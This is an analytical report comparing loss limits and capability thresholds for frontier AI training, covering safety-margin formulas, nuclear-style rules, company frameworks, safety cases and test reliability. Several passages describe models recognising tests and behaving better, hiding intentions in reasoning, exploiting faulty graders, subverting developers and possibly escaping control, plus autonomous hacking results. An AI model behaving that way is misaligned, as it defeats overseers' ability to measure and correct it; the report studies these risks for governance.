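Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's measure of general capability. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

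Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) offers some independent support for this. The paper is sceptical about predicting performance on practical tasks, but it notes that many researchers have found such predictions more stable when they start from pretraining loss.

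Loss also has an important advantage over training compute, because better algorithms don't weaken a limit on loss. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many with far less. As 机器之心 reports, these included some models that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have stopped them. Discussing OpenAI's proposal, Tenobrus, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right metric, but thought it much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

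A developer can also read the loss during pretraining, before the model has learned to use tools or pursue tasks. It could stop the run when the loss reached the agreed value, which it can't do with a test of the finished model. Testers also calculate the loss directly from the model's probabilities, so they don't have to find the right prompt or get the model to perform at its best.

Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on in many possible schemes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her and largely agrees, although he thinks loss misses at least half of the picture. Cotra's view is compatible with most of the objections below, because a scheme can use loss without relying on it alone.

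### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

The most serious objection is that a model can become much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. Kaplan demonstrated this by combining OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's capability scores. IT之家 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
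| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI used large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. A limit that allowed losses down to 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

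The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that, like Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on benchmarks that only the company has, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Outsiders therefore can't check the exact gaps. But only a very bad index would show a 22-point difference between equally capable models, and few people who have used GPT-4o and o3 would call them equally capable.

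We can roughly convert the effect of reinforcement learning into an equivalent drop in loss. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scored 10 points more. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to a drop of about 0.06, the whole distance from 0.76 to the start of Pachocki's window. Two models are a weak basis for a conversion rate, and the rate is probably different at lower losses. Still, the calculation suggests that a developer could gain a great deal of capability from reinforcement learning without moving any closer to the limit.

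In his list of challenges, Pachocki concedes the main point, that written reasoning drastically increases capability without reducing perplexity. He responds that later training draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. If he is right, there is a maximum capability that reinforcement learning can reach at each level of loss, and a limit on loss would eventually hold progress back.

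Nobody has shown where that ceiling is, and OpenAI's history suggests that it may be far above the capability of a model fresh from pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. If the industry had agreed in 2023 never to go below a loss of 0.90, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted o1 and o3. Loss limits become less effective as reinforcement learning improves, much as compute limits do as algorithms improve.

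Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, says that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak. Loss is therefore well suited to a trigger threshold, but less suited to certifying that a model that hasn't reached the threshold is safe. A hard limit on loss could still prevent one route to danger, provided that nobody assumes every model that hasn't reached the limit is harmless.

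### Gaming the number and shifting the risk

The second drawback Kaplan raises is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers now compete to lower their losses, but under a limit, a developer near the permitted value would want its loss to look worse without weakening the model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could do this at almost no cost, for example by adjusting its training methods.

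If the agreed test text is code, a developer could get around the limit by leaving much of the code out of pretraining, measuring the loss, and then teaching the model to program later. It could also end the official pretraining run early and call the rest something else. To prevent this, the agreement would have to define pretraining to include any later training on large amounts of text. Deciding what to count towards a compute threshold is a similar problem.

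This objection is strong against companies' self-reported figures, but weaker where an outsider can observe how they work. Researchers need an accurate measure of loss to choose between designs. If a company's staff used one number for those decisions while the company reported another, an embedded evaluator would have a fair chance of noticing. Deliberately low scores are also a problem for capability tests, so Kaplan's point is more an argument against using loss alone than for any particular replacement.

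The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. If a task or its grader has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it and may carry the habit into other work. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of such training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

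Kaplan also cites test results that appear to favour larger pretrained models. Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because it covers four models from one company, which may differ in much more than the size of their pretraining. IT之家 notes Kaplan's warning that the models' growing awareness of tests makes the results harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

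Pachocki has the opposite fear, that better pretraining will produce models people can't oversee. Kaplan partly agrees. According to IT之家, he admits that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. So each company gives reasons to worry about the stage that the other's argument would restrict less. Limiting only one stage would probably move some of the danger to the other.

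### One predictor, two readings

A common limit also needs a common unit. Loss per token isn't one, because developers use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens before a model processes it. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that models of identical capacity can have very different losses because of their tokenisers and vocabularies.

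Suppose a text is 1,200 bytes long, where a byte is roughly one letter or symbol of English text or code. Company A's tokeniser cuts it into 300 tokens of 4 bytes each, and Company B's cuts it into 400 tokens of 3 bytes. The two companies' predictors are equally good, and each has a total loss of 240 nats over the text.

- Company A reports 240 / 300 = 0.80 nats per token.
- Company B reports 240 / 400 = 0.60 nats per token.

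With a limit of 0.70, Company B would have to stop while Company A could continue, although neither is ahead. Company B could get around the limit by adopting Company A's tokeniser, which would raise its reported loss by a third. For comparison, OpenAI's loss fell by only 23% between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open mathematics problems.

This problem has a simple solution, which is to divide by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens and, by convention, to express the result in bits:

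bits per byte = loss per token in nats / (0.693 × bytes per token)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. Company A's loss is 0.80 / (0.693 × 4) = 0.29 bits per byte, and Company B's is 0.60 / (0.693 × 3) = 0.29 bits per byte. An agreement that set the limit in bits per byte would treat the two companies alike.

Differences in the test data are harder to remove. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well and legal prose less well, whatever unit the loss is measured in. Pachocki says that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 had seen such different training data that their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general capability. Loss is also most reliably connected to ability among models with the same data, tokeniser and basic design, so the loss at which OpenAI's models become strong at mathematics may not be the same for Anthropic's or Google's.

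The companies could ask an independent body to assemble a secret text from many fields and run every base model on it. The text would have to be new, so that no model had trained on it, and the body would have to rerun older models whenever it replaced the text. The body would also need access to the base model, because reinforcement learning changes the probabilities that a finished model gives to ordinary text. None of this seems impossible, and Pachocki expects developers could find transferable measures if they committed to transparency. But other developers can't adopt OpenAI's current scale as it is, because the test text is OpenAI's private code.

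Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because changes in loss from one model to the next in the same family matter most at first. These changes are enough to track progress. They also suggest a different kind of limit, in which each company promises not to go more than a certain percentage below the loss of its own best model on a given date. Companies could apply this rule without sharing a test text. However, the rule would preserve their relative positions, and companies that were behind would have little reason to accept a limit that the leader had already passed.

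### The unknown floor

No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because some of what comes next is unpredictable even in principle. A programmer may choose one of several equally sensible names for a variable. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how much of this unpredictability OpenAI's test data contains. We can write the loss as

loss = floor + avoidable error

where only the second part can shrink. An invented comparison shows why this matters for setting limits. If the floor is 0.50, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 reduces its avoidable error from 0.26 to 0.20, or by 23%. If the floor is 0.65, the same step reduces it from 0.11 to 0.05, or by 55%. The reported loss changes by exactly the same amount in both cases, but in the second the model has eliminated more than half of the errors it could still correct.

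Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, even as small reductions in loss bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, the spacing that suits early limits would be too wide for later ones. A flattening curve could also mislead people into thinking that development had become less dangerous. People can choose a first limit close to today's values without knowing where the floor is, but this uncertainty is a good reason not to fix a long series of evenly spaced limits in advance.

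### Which ability appears at which loss?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, responded to the curve by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it. Pachocki had already admitted that this was true of OpenAI.

This undermines any claim that a particular loss is known to be safe. A developer that sets the limit at 0.70 because it expects trouble there is extrapolating from a handful of earlier models. The dangerous ability could appear earlier, at 0.74, or at a loss the developer has already reached, once it applies enough reinforcement learning.

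But the same uncertainty is one of the better arguments for such a limit. O'Shei wants developers to test models in isolated environments instead, checking what tasks they can complete and whether they respect their permissions. He argues correctly that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with access to other software, and such tests are much closer to actual harm. Yet a loss limit, like a compute limit, also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which is why Pachocki wants a measure detached from specific tasks.

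The curve may also be inaccurate. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries its shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data. He also mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for GPT-4o's change of tokeniser from cl100k to o200k.

The tokeniser change could affect the flat early part of the curve. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to fit more bytes into each token, and an equally good predictor would have a higher loss per token. If each token became 3% longer, for instance, GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.94 with the new tokeniser. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a larger improvement than it appears.

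The same change doesn't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came well after GPT-4o. For a new tokeniser alone to lower OpenAI's measured loss from 0.90 to 0.76, its tokens would have to be about 16% shorter. The fall could have another artificial cause; for example, newer models might have trained on more code that resembles the test set. But it coincided with a large improvement in mathematics, and Anthropic's latest internal model also has a much lower loss and a higher capability score. These are good reasons to think the improvement is at least partly real. They don't show that the curve has the right slope, which a numerical limit would depend on.

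### Combining loss with other measures

Mowshowitz complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity. Four days later, Kaplan offered his combination of capability tests, monitor-evasion tests and tracking of AI's effect on research. According to Faisal, the capability measure could be a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

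Kaplan asks how well loss can help prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so it makes sense for him to measure the acceleration of research directly. Pachocki also wants to avoid that outcome, but he is equally concerned about unexpected abilities in general. A direct measure of research speed could miss a new ability to deceive people or attack computer networks.

The capability score also has weaknesses. Anthropic calculates it with mostly private benchmarks, so, like loss, it is hard to compare between companies. Developers can measure it only after much of the training is finished. It may also become less informative when it matters most. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

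Loss and a capability score can partly make up for each other's faults. Suppose that developers had to stop if a base model's loss fell below 0.88 or a finished model's capability score rose above 140. On Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o would pass both tests. The capability limit would stop o1 and o3, which a loss limit alone would miss. The loss limit would stop GPT-4.5, even though its score of 137 is within the permitted range. That stop could be justified because the score only describes GPT-4.5 as OpenAI finished it. The low loss suggests that heavy reinforcement learning on the same base model could have produced something much stronger.

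The two companies are closer on this than headlines about their exchange suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan wants developers to track his preferred measures alongside pretraining loss. They have not yet agreed whether reaching a particular loss should by itself oblige a company to stop.

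## How is a limit set with margin, and when may it be raised?

A limit has to be set below the point where danger begins, and the distance between the two is the safety margin. If danger began at a capability score of 140, a limit of 140 would be too late, because the model keeps improving between tests and the developer needs time to confirm a bad result and stop. The test may also have understated what the model could do, and people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

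### A formula for the margin

Suppose a developer limits the length of hacking job that a model can finish on its own, measured by the hours a skilled person would need for it. In this invented example, analysts think danger begins at 40 hours. The limit is

limit = danger level / (m × 2^((T + R)/d))

Here d is the number of months the quantity takes to double, T is the number of months between checks, and R is the number of months from a bad result to an effective stop. The error factor m is how many times greater the model's true ability may be than its measured ability.

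The formula covers the worst case, in which a model scores just under the limit and nobody acts. The next test comes T months later, and development continues for another R months before it stops. By then the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^((T + R)/d), and the true value may be m times the measured one. Setting the limit at the danger level divided by both factors keeps the true value from exceeding the danger level even in this case.

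With d = 4, T = 3, R = 1 and m = 2, the quantity doubles once before development stops, so the limit is 40 / (2 × 2) = 10 hours, a quarter of the danger level. If the quantity doubles every seven months instead, it grows by a factor of 2^(4/7), or about 1.49, and the limit rises to 13.5 hours, about a third of the danger level.

| Doubling time (months) | Time between checks (months) | Response time (months) | Error factor | Limit, if danger begins at 40 hours |
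|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 hours |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 13.5 hours |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 hours |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14.1 hours |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4.2 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 hours |

As the row with no delays shows, a developer that monitors continuously and can stop at once may set the limit at 20 hours instead of 10. The limit can't go higher because more frequent testing doesn't correct the test's inaccuracy.

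Response time depends on what the developer has to do, and stopping can be quick. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop a research job from producing more model output within 35 seconds of an order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says OpenAI expects its teams to pause any activity that looks like a breach of a critical security boundary if they can't dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. Repairs take longer, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days.

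This difference matters for trigger thresholds because training continues while the developer adds safeguards, so the margin has to cover the whole time it takes to build them. If that takes six months, the value in the example drops to 4.2 hours. A trigger threshold can therefore need a wider margin than a hard limit, even though it seems less strict.

The error factor, m, accounts for both how far today's test understates a model's ability and how much better elicitation may add later. If true ability is 1.3 times what the test shows, and better elicitation later raises it by another 50%, m is 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2. The later gains are likely to be larger once a model is public. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* argues that no team of testers can find everything that internet users will find after release, and that developers should set thresholds accordingly. Models with published weights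 need the largest allowance, because outsiders can keep modifying them.

For pretraining loss, where lower values mean stronger models, the developer adds the margin to the danger level. It can read the loss throughout the run, so delay hardly matters, but the margin has to allow for what reinforcement learning will add afterwards. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 was equivalent to a drop in loss of very roughly 0.06. If danger began at 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities, a margin of 0.06 would put the limit at 0.76, which OpenAI has already reached. A margin of 0.03 would put it at 0.73, two or three months away at the past year's pace. Both the conversion to loss and the choice of 0.70 are rough, but the figures suggest that a first limit with a proper margin would have to apply almost immediately.

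### When nobody knows the danger level

We have so far treated the danger level as a known number, but in AI it is a guess. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes may give a very wide range of plausible values instead of a clear threshold.

The limit is proportional to the estimated danger level, so if the estimate is off by some factor, the limit is off by the same factor. Suppose the analysts who chose 40 hours think the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 160. The formula then gives limits from 2.5 to 40 hours. A developer that uses the 40-hour estimate and sets its limit at 10 hours has a fourfold margin if danger begins at 40 hours. If danger begins at 10 hours, the developer has no margin, and in the worst case its model reaches four times the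 danger level before anyone stops it.

The developer could plan for a low estimate instead. If the analysts estimate a 5% chance that danger begins below 10 hours, a limit of 2.5 hours keeps the chance of passing the danger point to about 5%. But the developer would have to stop earlier, probably unnecessarily. With a doubling time of four months, a model reaches 2.5 hours eight months before it reaches 10. Whether the extra safety is worth eight months depends on how much risk is acceptable, which a better formula can't determine.

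In the example, perfect tests and an instant response would together reduce the margin by a factor of four, but estimates of the danger level differ by a factor of 16. Research into how attacks succeed, and what stops them today, could therefore do more to justify a higher limit than another round of tests on the model.

### What nuclear regulation separates

American nuclear regulators also have to act before a dangerous value is reached, and they use several kinds of rule to do so. *Technical specifications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), sets out these rules for reactors. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for AI.

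| Nuclear rule | How it works | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Caps a process variable to protect the barriers that hold radioactivity in. An operator that exceeds it must shut the reactor down | A hard limit |
| Limiting safety system setting | Sets off automatic protection early enough to prevent the variable from exceeding the safety limit | An automatic pause of a training run |
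| Limiting condition for operation | States the lowest performance of equipment that safe operation requires. If the equipment falls short, the operator shuts down or follows an approved remedy | A rule that training may continue only while containment and monitoring work |
| Surveillance requirement | Requires tests, calibration and inspection | Scheduled capability tests and checks of the monitors |

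Much of this structure carries over to AI. Regulators require a limiting condition for the instruments that detect significant deterioration of the reactor's coolant boundary, so an operator can't carry on when those instruments stop working. An AI developer could likewise stop training whenever its monitoring fails, even without a theory of how an AI catastrophe would unfold. It could also make the first response automatic. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 already include a rule that the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time.

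The rule about restarting would also work for AI, if an authority existed to apply it. When a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, find the cause and record what it did to prevent a repeat. The operator may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it. AI developers usually decide for themselves whether to resume.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, argued in his resignation letter that AI laboratories should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* summarises the letter. He also thinks the industry needs new science, which no other industry can supply, to make models behave safely when nobody is watching.

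Nuclear power's numerical limits are much harder to copy. They come from a safety analysis of the particular plant. In an example from the NRC, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the operating limit is also 1,325. Engineers can defend this limit because they know what pressure does to steel and have worked through specified accidents. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model with a given score on a hacking test would cause a power grid to fail. The test score is also less trustworthy than a pressure reading, since a model may recognise a test and behave differently. And a reactor's design stays largely the same for decades, while each new frontier model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. OpenAI gives this last reason for doubting that its own safety arguments can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

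An AI developer can therefore adopt automatic stops, set minimum standards for its monitors and require outside permission to restart, but it can't claim that its main limit is as well founded as a reactor's pressure limit.

### The margins written for AI so far

Early company policies dealt with growth between checks by setting a testing interval. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies it compared typically called for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute (computation adjusted for improvements in method) doubled. Testers would first fine-tune the model for dangerous capabilities, so that the results came closer to showing its full abilities.

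Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a larger increase between tests, which *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* considered potentially unsafe. The paper cited evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and inferred that a model's risks might change over a threefold increase or less. The formula above assumes steady doubling, but if an ability emerges suddenly, the average growth rate is a poor guide to what could happen between two tests.

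Intervals based on effective compute adjust to the pace of development, so a company that scales up faster has to test sooner. But the adjustment for better methods is very uncertain. If methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute doubles in about seven and a half months, even with the same hardware. If they become ten times as efficient, the doubling takes just over three and a half months. Two honest companies could therefore disagree about when the next test was due.

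Google DeepMind builds in margin by setting an alert threshold below the critical capability level, where the serious risk begins. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company treats this as an early warning that a later version may reach the critical level. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the company's framework, which requires internal governance bodies to review and approve a response plan at that point. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025. Google thought that revised versions might reach the critical level within the next few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. A few months' notice is enough only if the safeguards can be built in that time.

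Meta's 2025 framework also set two levels. According to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic scenario, and would stop development if the model could uniquely enable one. xAI's rule, covered in the same comparison, was much more exact and required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit was easy to check, but it wasn't tied to any threat scenario, and nobody could say how much margin it left before a model became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

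The European Union's Code of Practice helps developers comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Measure 4.1 of the code commits signatories to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, and to apply safety margins that allow for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. The formula above covers only the growth and measurement of capability, so it makes no allowance for failed safeguards. Signatories set and justify their own thresholds, so two companies could comply with very different margins.

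Raman and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, recommend acting when a model's contribution to risk becomes "substantial", before it becomes severe. For a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. If self-replication is the red line, they would put the threshold several levels earlier.

A limit set halfway to the danger level is easy to understand, but a factor of two is a modest margin. With a doubling time of four months, it covers either four months of growth if the test is perfect or a test error of a factor of two if there is no growth, but not both.

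Raman and colleagues give more rigorous advice on uncertain test results. A developer can compare either the average result or the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. Suppose a model must not raise volunteers' success rate by more than 20 percentage points, and a trial finds an increase of 12 points with an interval from 2 to 22. The model passes if the developer uses the average but fails if they use the upper end. Raman and colleagues would treat the overlap as a reason to run a larger trial. With four times as many volunteers, the interval would be about half as wide. If the average stayed at 12, the interval would run from 7 to 17, and the model would pass on both measures. This approach gives developers a reason to run good trials, because a small, imprecise trial makes it harder to pass.

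They also warn against making thresholds too strict. If any detectable increase in capability counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for small increases, which are useful as early signs. They would use such findings to prompt more testing. Not every danger needs the same margin. They think it may make sense to set a firm limit earlier for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, because new physical defences usually take longer than software patches.

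Their most contentious recommendation is that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can get around them with cleverly worded prompts or remove them by further training. This reasoning is hard to dispute for published weights, but less convincing for a model that stays on the developer's computers, where staff can monitor its use and switch it off. A rule that gave no credit for good monitoring would also give developers less reason to build it.

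### The safety case as the condition for going on

Developers could be required to have an accepted safety case before going beyond a hard limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well, so a developer would have to explain why a model is safe enough to train. "Safe enough" means that the risk is not unacceptable, so somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept.

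The developer starts with a main claim, such as "continuing this training run will not cause serious harm". It breaks this into smaller claims that together would make the main one true, gives evidence for each, and states its assumptions. Reviewers can then dispute the evidence, argue that the smaller claims don't add up to the main one, or point out a danger the developer left out. If the developer presents only a collection of test results, reviewers have much less to challenge, because nobody has said what the results are supposed to prove.

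In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation should be a requirement for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described a full safety case as something it was still building towards. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains, the guidelines rely on three kinds of protection, and each needs its own evidence:

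- *Alignment training.* Developers check the training data with AI agents and by hand, and adjust the graders to penalise cheating. The graders must not see the model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to hide its intentions there.
- *Containment.* Security teams use versions of the model from the training run itself to look for ways out of the sealed environment, and fix any that they find.
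- *Monitoring.* A live system is tuned to miss as few harmful actions as possible. It alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. This puts a small hard limit inside the safety case, where it belongs because much of the evidence for alignment comes from tests that the model might recognise.

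The guidelines also provide for internal objections. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists written dissents and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and work out why. According to IT之家, several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can veto the run. The managers responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

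Several vetoes are better than one, but these all belong to senior people in a company that loses money when training stops. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. He wants prevented or abandoned attempts at misconduct to count as incidents, and he doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, about relying on a list of risks, since it can leave out the one that matters. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model.

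Outsiders have begun to test the kind of claims that such a case depends on. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026, and described their work as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place six people in the company for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the four claims that Apollo will examine:

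1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claims depend on one another. A record without subversion is good evidence for the third claim only if the fourth is true, since otherwise attempts may have gone unnoticed. An assessor who refuted the fourth claim would therefore weaken much of the case, even without finding any misconduct. The second claim depends on the model not recognising the tests. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including supporting evidence, so readers will sometimes have to take a finding on trust.

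Another problem with a safety case for going past a limit is that the model it concerns doesn't exist yet. In August 2026, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Smaller runs are a sensible way to collect evidence without taking the full risk, but they work less well if the dangerous behaviour appears only at the larger scale.

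A developer can limit that problem by granting permission in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. The argument for allowing one stage doesn't justify the next, because the model then has access to more systems and people.

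### When a limit is reached and raised again

Suppose the developer in the hacking example reaches its limit of 10 hours, presents a safety case and raises the limit by 50%. It does the same at 15, 22.5 and just under 34 hours. The fourth increase permits about 51 hours, well past the assumed danger level of 40. In each safety case, the developer could truthfully have said that the next model would be at most 50% more capable than one already judged safe. If no review delayed the work, the model would have gone from 10 to 40 hours in eight months, just as it would have without a limit.

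Raman and colleagues see the same slippery slope when developers judge each new model against existing ones. They particularly object when a developer justifies an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's own previous release. Like a risk threshold, the safety case needs a fixed baseline, such as the world without AI assistance.

The developer can also check a proposed increase against the formula, because a higher limit should correspond to a change in one of its terms. If the developer starts testing every two weeks instead of every three months and nothing else changes, the limit rises from 10 hours to about 15. If it eliminates all delay, the limit rises to 20. To go higher, it needs more accurate tests or good evidence that danger begins at a higher level than people thought, perhaps because defences have improved. If the only change is that the model has reached the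 limit, there is no reason to raise it.

Altman and Brockman want limits to loosen over time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. On that view, evidence of good alignment isn't enough to justify every increase. A monitor that was good enough below one limit also may not be good enough above it. Each increase therefore needs new evidence, and the permission should lapse if the monitor works less well than the safety case claimed.

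Deciding in advance what evidence will be enough makes it harder to lower the standard under pressure, and so does giving the decision to somebody else. A reactor's technical specifications are attached to its operating licence once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has approved them, so the operator can't rewrite a limit on the day it reaches it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee OpenAI's safety decisions, which is a stronger check than leaving them to the research team but a weaker one than requiring an outside regulator's permission.

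## How reliable are the tests that show whether a limit has been reached?

A capability limit and the safety case that would let a developer go past it both depend on tests. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer under controlled conditions has that ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been given too little time, the wrong tools or a badly worded instruction. The difference between what a model does in a test and the most it could do is called the elicitation gap.

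Testers could easily miss an ability by ending a test too soon. In a hacking test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff asked Astra, working with up to 64 helper agents, to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

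Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests of Astra. OpenAI's staff saw Astra produce a working attack on a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. The targets differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a regulator with only Irregular's results could have judged the model to be below a limit it had already passed. OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

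A success can also mislead if the model reaches it by an unintended route. In one task from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw. It then recalled a different one, published in 2024, and used it to take over the program. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used previously unknown flaws in some of its attacks, so its success did not come only from recalling published flaws.

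### What a time horizon measures

METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known attempt to put a model's ability to work alone on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

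p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a person needs for it, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

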